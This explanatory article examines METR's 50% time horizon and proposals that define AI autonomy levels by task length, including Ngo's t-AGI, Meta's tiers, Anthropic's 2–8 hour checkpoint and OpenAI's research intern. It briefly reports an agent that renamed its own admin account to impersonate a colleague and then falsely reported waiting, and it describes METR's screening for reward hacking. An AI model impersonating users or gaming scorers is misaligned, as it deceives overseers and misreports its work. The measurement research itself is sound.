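# Task-duration horizons as a criterion for AI agent autonomy levels

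## What are task-duration horizons and autonomy levels?

A task-duration horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. An autonomy level is a named or numbered step on a scale of how independently an agent works. Some researchers and companies have combined the two by defining autonomy levels in hours, days or weeks of human work.

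### Agents and their levels

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program, opening a web page or sending a message. The software passes the result of each action back to the model, which generates the next action. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, called steps, until the model signals that the task is done or something stops it.

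Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "AI agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on models that direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which makes it awkward to use when asking how independent a particular agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under this definition, a system can be an agent even if a person approves every action it takes.

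"Autonomy" also has more than one meaning. In robotics it usually means the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues, starts from that usage but treats autonomy as a choice by developers, defining it as the extent to which they design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that could do a whole job alone, but whose developers make it ask before each action, has a lot of autonomy by the first definition and very little by the second.

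A level summarizes all this in a label for people who have not studied the system, such as a manager deciding whether to leave an agent running over the weekend or a regulator deciding which products to inspect. They want to know how much human attention the agent needs. Wrong guesses cause problems. Lassiter and Bent describe a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

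### The 50% time horizon

Suppose a newspaper rates its crosswords by how long they take an experienced solver. A newcomer finishes nearly all the five-minute puzzles, about half of the twenty-minute ones and hardly any of the hour-long ones. The newcomer's 50% time horizon is twenty minutes. It would be the same whether the newcomer spent ten minutes or a whole afternoon on each puzzle, because the ratings are based on the experienced solver's time.

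METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced time horizons as a measure for AI agents in March 2025. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times paid professionals on the tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which it would expect an agent to succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, the length at which METR would expect the agent to succeed 80% of the time, is shorter.

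Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the horizon of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at four minutes, about as long as a person needs to look up a fact online. By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, it could succeed around half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of roughly twelve hours.

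In this literature, human time means the time a skilled outsider takes to do a task. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little more than the written instructions. METR therefore compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knows the project.

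METR also uses "task" in a restricted sense, requiring the parts of a long task to depend on one another. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. Its main example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

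Task-duration horizons appeal to people drawing up autonomy levels because outsiders can understand a day's work more easily than a benchmark score of 61%. Cotra, who works at METR, considers them the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. The familiar unit also misleads people, since "a five-hour horizon" sounds like an agent that works alone for five hours. METR (2026) lists this misreading first in a note on the method's limits, explaining that the horizon is "not the length of time AIs can work independently" but the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

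### Four lengths of one task

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the different lengths of time involved. A small charity has eleven years of donor records in spreadsheets, and its manager asks an agent to move them into a new database and check that the yearly totals still match. A freelance programmer who had never seen the files would need about eight hours. The manager could supervise closely by having the agent stop for approval after each of five batches, or could start the agent at six in the evening, go home, and check the result at eight the next morning. In an unlucky overnight run, the agent misreads a date format, finds that the totals disagree, and redoes most of the work twice.

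| | Approval after each batch | Overnight | Overnight, with the date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Run time | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Steps | 140 | 140 | 400 |
| Longest unattended time | 10 minutes | 14 hours | 14 hours |

Human time is a property of the task, so it does not depend on how well the agent performs. It is the only one of the four that a time horizon uses. Nguyen and Fithian state that the method ignores how long the AIs take.

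Run time is how long an agent works, measured by the clock. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Run time is a poor guide to ability because a better agent may well finish the same work sooner. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own figures, which record how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

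Unattended time is how long people leave the agent without watching, answering or correcting it. In the charity's case, it rises from ten minutes in the first column to fourteen hours in the second because the manager went home. The agent itself did not change, and for thirteen of those fourteen hours it was not working.

People do confuse these quantities, and published figures make it easy. Around the start of 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption, and only one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches lasted more than about 42 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. These figures appear to conflict if both are read as how long the AI works on its own. Anthropic explains that METR's figure measures the difficulty of tasks in a test without human interaction, while its own measures elapsed time in real use, where users interrupt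 and the agent stops to ask questions.

The remaining measure, the number of steps, looks the most direct, but it can reflect an agent's failures as well as the length of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's required length, which is what the work demands, from its realised length, which is what a given run uses. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. This happened on the charity's unlucky night, when the agent took more steps to do a job that was no bigger than usual.

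Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the office chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. After 98 actions and 22 minutes, the run ended with the repository not copied and the agent's account still renamed.

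That run would rank above one in which a competent agent messaged the right person and finished quickly, whether length is measured in steps or minutes. The measures of realised length also disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) although the individual decisions are simple. Human time is much closer to required length, because it does not depend on how any agent's run went. But it is still the length that a *person* requires, and a job can be slow for people for reasons that hardly affect a machine, or slow for a machine for reasons that hardly affect people.

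### What a level can rest on

Different "autonomy levels" scales grade different things. Some grade the user's role, like the one in the essay by Feng and colleagues, which runs from directing the work to only observing it. Others grade what people allow the agent to do, like the five-level scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). At A0 the agent may only observe, and at A1 it may also analyse and propose. At A2 it may take consequential actions once a human or an equivalent outside check has approved them. At A3 it may take them by itself within set bounds, and at A4 it may also delegate to other agents.

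Other scales, including those built on time horizons, rate an agent by capability, meaning what it has shown it can do. On the permission scale, the charity's agent worked at A2 when the manager approved each batch and at A3 when the manager went home. On a horizon scale, it is at the same level both times because its test results are the same.

Several recent frameworks distinguish an agent's capability from its permission to act. *ARC* (2026), which is about robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that can run a warehouse unaided, for example, is not automatically permitted to work as freely in a care home. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents on both and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability. Someone must still decide how much autonomy to grant within that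 limit.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for an agent's operational reach, and points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The time a task takes a human doesn't show whether its results can be undone either. Five hours of work is the same length whether it ends in a draft report or a round of payments.

Nobody would call an agent with a four-minute horizon a worker. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November 2026 update, according to which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. People assign each other week-long jobs, so it is now a practical question whether completing such tasks half the time justifies a name such as "autonomous worker".

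An agent's task-duration horizon is some evidence of its autonomy, since an agent that could never complete a week's work could hardly be called autonomous for week-long jobs. But calling an agent autonomous also suggests that a manager can hand over the job and turn to other things. An agent that fails at half of its week-long jobs, without the manager knowing in advance which ones, does not obviously meet that standard. METR itself warns that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the agent.

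METR also asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job with no help. In January 2026, METR said there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human.

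## Who defines agent levels by task length?

METR offers its time horizon as a measure of capability and does not sort models into named levels. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, also classes the time horizon as "an empirical capability metric". However, it also calls the horizon "autonomy time", a name that suggests a level of independence.

Defining a level by task length means choosing a length, how often the agent must succeed, which tasks count, and whose working time is used to measure them. Most level schemes use other criteria. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its levels on the user's role, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) bases them on how complex the steps of a workflow are, and *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) puts autonomy and horizon on separate axes. But since 2023, at least five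 proposals have described a level of AI in hours, days or longer. Richard Ngo, Anthropic and a team at Meta used duration to define their levels. OpenAI has used it more loosely, once in a scale of five stages and once in a milestone for automated research.

### Ngo's t-AGI

In 2023 Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a matter of degree. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. The system itself can take longer. A one-minute AGI would beat experts who had a minute to look up a fact or answer questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI would beat experts given an hour at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-day AGI would beat those given a day at negotiating business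 deals or developing new apps. For a one-month AGI, the tasks include founding a startup and writing an operating system. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be split into parts that do not need the full context.

Ngo's scale resembles METR's, but METR lets its professionals finish the task, whereas Ngo stops the experts at time *t* and compares the quality of their work with the AI's. The same job can therefore fall at several levels. For example, an AI might soon summarize a very long novel as well as an expert could in an afternoon. An expert with a month would trace connections across the whole book, and only a one-month AGI could be expected to compete with that.

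Ngo's standard is also much broader. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's software tasks is not necessarily a five-hour AGI, which would have to beat people at most kinds of intellectual work. Ngo gave examples of suitable tasks but no test suite. He judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

One difficulty is that an expert may finish a task quickly only because of earlier work. A leading string theorist can answer some questions in a second that no AI of 2023 could answer, but only after decades of thought. Ngo replied that such questions are cherry-picked. If an engineer spends a month working out the principles of a new kind of laser sensor, that research is a one-month task, and quizzing the engineer about it afterwards is not a fair one-second task. METR's use of outsiders reduces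 the same problem.

A harder objection is that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing that sensor might each take a person a month, yet a language model could plausibly manage the summary years before the design. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become feasible at once, but predicted that they would become feasible closer together than one would expect without the framework. Every duration-based level depends on some version of this prediction. If month-long tasks became feasible over a span of twenty years, people would learn very little about a system from the label "one-month AGI".

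Forecasters found the scale useful straight away because it gave them a common axis for comparing their differing predictions. Ngo's very rough guess was that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI to speed up AI research, guessed 2,000 seconds for 2026 and no limit for 2027. Later forecasts use METR's horizon instead. Extending its trend from 2024 gives a horizon of several weeks by 2028, when many people might be willing to call the agents AGI. These forecasts use task length to date the progress of AI in general and have no bearing on how closely anyone should supervise a particular agent.

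### Meta's five task tiers

D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest duration scale in *ADEPTS*, a design framework for AI products. They sort agents into five tiers by how long a competent person would need for the tasks the agents can complete: less than a minute, a minute to an hour, an hour to a day, a day to a week, and more than a week. They took the idea from METR's work on time horizons. They count only active working time, so waiting for a download doesn't add to a task's length.

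The researchers apply the scale to four kinds of agent, including humanoid robots. In the hour-to-a-day tier, a coding agent builds a basic web application with user accounts and a robot assembles a piece of furniture from instructions. One tier up, the coding agent reorganises a large codebase and the robot helps set up an entire event. These examples illustrate what each tier might involve, and the framework is not based on timed human attempts at them.

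To reach a tier, an agent must score "appropriately high" on benchmarks for that tier and every tier below it. Including the lower tiers makes sense because an agent that occasionally finishes a week-long project but fails at simple tasks such as renaming files shouldn't rank at the top. Whoever builds the benchmark decides what counts as appropriately high, so two companies could put the same agent in different tiers without either making a mistake.

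D'Oro and colleagues call these capability tiers and intend them to give engineers, designers and policy reviewers a shared vocabulary. Each agent gets separate ratings for task length, how well it clarifies ambiguous requests, how well it judges its own progress and how it handles safety, among other things. An agent could therefore be in the top tier for task length but the bottom tier for noticing that its instructions are incoherent.

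### Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more dangerous, included a checkpoint defined by task length. A model reached it if it could autonomously perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Anthropic added this easier checkpoint because the two thresholds above it are hard to test for directly. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

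The checkpoint was a screening test. A model that could not handle such tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so failing was enough to rule out both thresholds, while passing was much less conclusive. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have stronger protections against model theft in place or nearly in place, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the full threshold.

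Anthropic introduced the checkpoint in October 2024, replacing a stricter rule about "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the earlier rule, a model with that ability would have triggered higher safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered called for the higher standard. It did not explain there why it chose two and eight hours.

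The checkpoint had more than one definition. The policy's detailed wording measures tasks by the hours a "domain expert" would need. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the requirement as reliably completing a majority of tasks that would take an *entry-level* Anthropic engineer 2–8 hours. A task that takes an expert two hours might well take a newcomer all day, so the two definitions could cover quite different work.

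The main test used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs with known fixes. Anthropic chose problems estimated to take more than one hour, a looser condition than two to eight hours. To pass, a model had to solve more than half of them on average over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 solved 16.6, or about 40%, and did not pass. Because the test averages results over a fixed set of tasks, its pass mark differs from a 50% time horizon. A model could pass by doing very well on the shorter problems and badly on the longest.

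A second test of the same checkpoint used a single METR task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A model crossed the threshold if it succeeded in 20% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, about a third, and Anthropic then stopped treating the task as useful for ruling anything out. So in May 2025 the same model was above the threshold on this test and below it on the other, which used a 50% standard.

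Claude Opus 4.5 came closer on the main test, solving 21 of the 45 problems it then contained, which Anthropic recorded as just below the threshold. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at nearly five hours, in the middle of the 2–8 hour range. The two results are compatible because the tasks and calculations differ, but a regulator would have drawn a different conclusion from each about whether the model had reached "2–8 hours".

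By then the higher threshold had become the more pressing problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the cutoffs Anthropic had set for ruling out that threshold with automated tests, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them heavy users of its coding agent. None thought the model could fully do an entry-level researcher's job. They found it excellent at well-specified tasks but lacking an employee's grasp of the overall goal. Anthropic concluded that the remaining limits would be on much longer tasks and much longer collaboration with people, and that assessing these might depend on new measures and expert judgement.

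The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, include no hours-based checkpoint. The company would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. These criteria are closer to what Anthropic worries about than a few hours of programming, but harder to test early. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, a role the 2–8 hour checkpoint had largely filled.

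### OpenAI's "agents" and its research intern

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-stage scale for tracking its progress toward AGI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, the company used AGI to mean an autonomous system that does better than people at most work with economic value. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* described the third stage, agents, as AI that can spend "several days taking actions on a user's behalf".

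OpenAI's own document, which Bloomberg reproduced, describes agents only as "systems that can take actions", according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). A program that books a restaurant table in ten seconds would fit that wording. The figure of several days may well have come from OpenAI's explanation to staff or reporters, but it looks more like an illustration of the agent stage than a condition for reaching it.

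The days in Bloomberg's phrase describe how long the system runs, so they don't measure a task-duration horizon. The other stages of OpenAI's scale aren't defined in days. Bloomberg reported that "reasoners" should match a person with a doctorate and no tools at basic problem-solving, and that the final stage is AI able to do an organisation's work. OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress.

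The research intern is a better example of a level defined partly by how long tasks take people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in October 2025 that it was plausible the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman's quoted words give no task length, but the goal included one by March 2026. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the goal as an intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

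On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, the company had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, and counted work that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days among those tasks. The system must therefore be able to do some tasks of that length, but the definition does not specify how many, or how often it must complete them. A system that finished only one in ten of its few-day tasks would fit the definition as well as one that finished nine in ten.

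This gives some force to a complaint in Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Companies often report on their own targets, and OpenAI did publish some of its evidence, including the unfavorable finding that its agents still need a lot of human steering. But outsiders could more easily dispute a claim that a system meets a stated success rate on a stated set of tasks than a claim about what it "can carry out".

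Press coverage can easily omit or change the duration. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quoted the definition without its duration of a few days, and the quotation still reads as complete. Kahn also wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI had grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need.

The intern level is defined as working under human direction. The next level appears to use a different criterion. Kahn describes the automated researcher planned for 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This criterion concerns who decides what to do, and a system could complete longer tasks without meeting it.

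### The case for duration

Task length puts very different work on one scale, which is the best reason to build levels on it despite such loose definitions and the absence of hours from Anthropic's latest thresholds. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on speeding up a piece of machine-learning code and on writing a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. The model's best result on the code was a 252-fold speed-up, and its compiler passed 69% of the complex tests. Few readers could compare those results, but Anthropic also estimated the human effort behind its benchmarks. A 200-fold speed-up represented about eight hours of work, and a compiler that passed 90% of the complex tests represented about forty. The model's best result therefore represented more than a working day of human effort on the first task, but less than a working week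 on the second. D'Oro and colleagues also chose human time so that they could compare robots with coding agents.

A scale based on task length also has no upper limit. A test of 45 problems stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them, as happened with several of Anthropic's tests within a year. A time scale can extend to weeks and months, provided that somebody finds longer tasks and works out how long people need for them. Ngo extended the idea to groups with the (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo uses "superintelligence" to mean something like a system that could beat eight billion people working for a year.

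Task length may also reflect a real limit on AI systems. Ngo argued that staying coherent for long is hard even for people, and that the longer a model works, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples. If these are the main obstacles, a task-length scale ranks systems by what limits them most. The ranking will be less dependable if the main obstacle is something else, such as forming new concepts, as with the month spent on the laser sensor.

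The measured horizon has also risen steadily enough for people to plan around it. It grew 600-fold in under four years, from GPT-4's four minutes to a forty-hour working week. A company that needs a year to improve its security can use such a trend to decide when to start. Anthropic's checkpoint relied on a similar idea, that models would manage a few hours of programming well before they could replace a researcher.

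People already hand out work by length. Explaining a job and checking the result takes time that does not shrink with the task. If that takes twenty minutes, a ten-minute task is not worth delegating. A two-day task may be, even to an agent that fails half the time. If failures are easy to spot, the manager saves about a day of work per attempt on average, minus the twenty minutes. An agent that moves from ten-minute tasks to two-day tasks has therefore become useful in a new way, and a level based on duration records that change in terms a manager can act on. The manager saves this time only if checking is quick, and saves nothing if it takes two days to find out whether the work is right.

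### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Length | Success standard | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's t-AGI (2023) | Any time *t* allowed to human experts, from a second to a year | Beats most experts on most tasks | Cognitive tasks of all kinds | Describing progress towards AGI by degrees |
| OpenAI's "agents" stage (2024) | "Several days" of the agent's own activity, in press reports only | None stated | Actions on a user's behalf | Tracking the company's progress towards AGI |
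| Anthropic's checkpoint (2024) | 2–8 hours for a domain expert, or for an entry-level engineer in the test description | Over 50% of problems on the main test, 20% of attempts on another | Software engineering | Ruling out more dangerous abilities and prompting preparation |
| Meta's task tiers (2025) | Five bands for a competent person, from under a minute to over a week | "Appropriately high" benchmark scores | Computer use, coding, search and physical work | A shared vocabulary for designing agents |
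| OpenAI's research intern (reached 2026) | Includes "a few days" for a skilled researcher | None stated | Well-defined research tasks under human direction | A milestone on the way to an automated researcher |

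## How is a 50% time horizon measured?

Several of these proposals give a task length but don't specify how often the agent must succeed, or on which tasks. METR's method specifies both by timing people on a set of tasks, testing agents on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in detail, and METR has since revised the task suite twice.

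### Timing people

The 2025 suite had 170 automatically scored tasks in three groups. The largest group, HCAST, had 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which could complete few longer tasks.

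METR used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. It generally gives its professionals the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible.

The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits this method because the fitted curve treats every doubling of task length as an equal step, and two hours is one doubling away from each programmer's time. It also limits the influence of one very slow worker.

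Failed attempts do not count towards the mean. If a third programmer gives up after six hours, the task is still rated at two hours, although the failure suggests that it is harder than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28–47%.

The choice of whom to time matters even more. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times but were worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times. Some tasks with a listed human time of five hours might therefore take a maintainer less than an hour.

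RE-Bench tasks, by contrast, all have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in attempts of seven to nine hours. This is closer to Ngo's t-AGI, which also fixes the time and compares the quality of the work.

Some tasks have no usable human timings, so researchers estimate how long they would take a person. In the original suite, they did this for 21 HCAST tasks. In the next version, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks used expert estimates, for example because too few people had succeeded at them. The gaps are worst among long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, probably in part because long tasks are expensive to time. METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For a 30-hour task, four attempts would take three working weeks of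 professional time, and perhaps half would fail.

### Running the agents

METR first sets the model up as an agent, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes anything that makes it fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the agent on a larger, separate set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs per task, or about a thousand runs in total. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

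Every run counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a cut-off based on human performance. An agent that completes most of an eight-hour task but misses the cut-off gets no credit.

METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores where necessary. Even when nothing goes wrong, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

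METR then weights the results, because many of the tasks are similar. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without this weighting, an agent that was good at one heavily represented kind of problem would get a misleadingly long horizon.

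### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a record of successes and failures for each task. For each agent, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities. If *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the formula is:

logit *p* = α + γ · log₂(*t*)

Logit *p*, or the log-odds of success, is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and positive when success is more likely. The term log₂(*t*) is the number of times one minute must double to reach *t*, so it is 0 for a one-minute task and 10 for a 1,024-minute task. α is therefore the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope, γ, is the change in the log-odds each time the task doubles in length, and it is negative because longer tasks are harder. METR chooses the values of α and γ that best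 match the agent's results.

At the 50% time horizon, *h*, the log-odds are zero. Setting α + γ · log₂(*h*) to zero and solving for *h* gives:

*h* = 2^(−α/γ)

Suppose α = 6 and γ = −0.6. Then −α/γ is 10, and the horizon is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours.

Kwa and colleagues write the curve with the horizon already in it. An equivalent version of their formula is:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

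Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β is the negative of the slope divided by the natural logarithm of 2. In the example, β is about 0.87. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1, so the chance of success is one half for any β.

The slope, γ, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With γ = −0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. The agent in the example has a 65% chance of success at 8.5 hours, 50% at 17 hours and 35% at 34 hours. If the charity's eight-hour database job resembled METR's tasks, the agent would have about a 66% chance of completing it.

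A second agent with α = 12 and γ = −1.2 would have the same 17-hour horizon, but very different chances on most other tasks:

| Human time | Chance of success, γ = −0.6 | Chance of success, γ = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 78% | 92% |
| 17 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 19% |

On one-hour jobs, the first agent fails about one time in twelve and the second less than one time in a hundred, so a manager with many such jobs would much prefer the second. The 50% horizon does not distinguish the two agents, but METR's 80% horizon partly does. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

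The curve can slope gently even if the agent is consistent, because tasks that take people the same time vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI. If human time perfectly predicted how hard a task is for the agent, the curve would drop steeply near the horizon. A weaker relationship means more long tasks that are easy for the agent and more short tasks that are hard for it, which flattens the curve.

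METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Their curves predicted results not used in the fitting more accurately than METR's did. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range the relationship is close to METR's straight line. Improving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons among older models, since the leading models' horizons rose above the flat range in 2025.

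### How precise are the estimates?

Kwa and colleagues calculate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many datasets drawn from the real one. For each dataset, they randomly draw task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, all with replacement, so the same item can appear more than once. They do this 10,000 times and take a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the results. Sampling by family matters because an agent that fails one task in a family will often fail others in it. Treating those failures as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

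The interval can still be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at roughly 12 hours, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from well under a full working day to well over a working week. Cotra explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those were guesses, and that the model had nearly exhausted the suite. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate falls to one half. The estimate then depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the well-tested range, and a few extra failures can move it by many hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

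METR's bootstrap treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. This figure assumes the errors are random. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than other qualified people, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

Growth rates are more dependable than individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that doubles every horizon does not change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. The growth rate may still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, because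 the human times for those tasks would be too short and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to models going back to 2019. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for its o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The horizon of o3 was above the trend line, and the researchers noted that progress might have sped up since 2024.

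They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 sampled failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder. Part of the growth in horizons therefore came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes.

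| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is the one discussed in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. These estimates come from more than one version of the suite, so small differences between them mean little.

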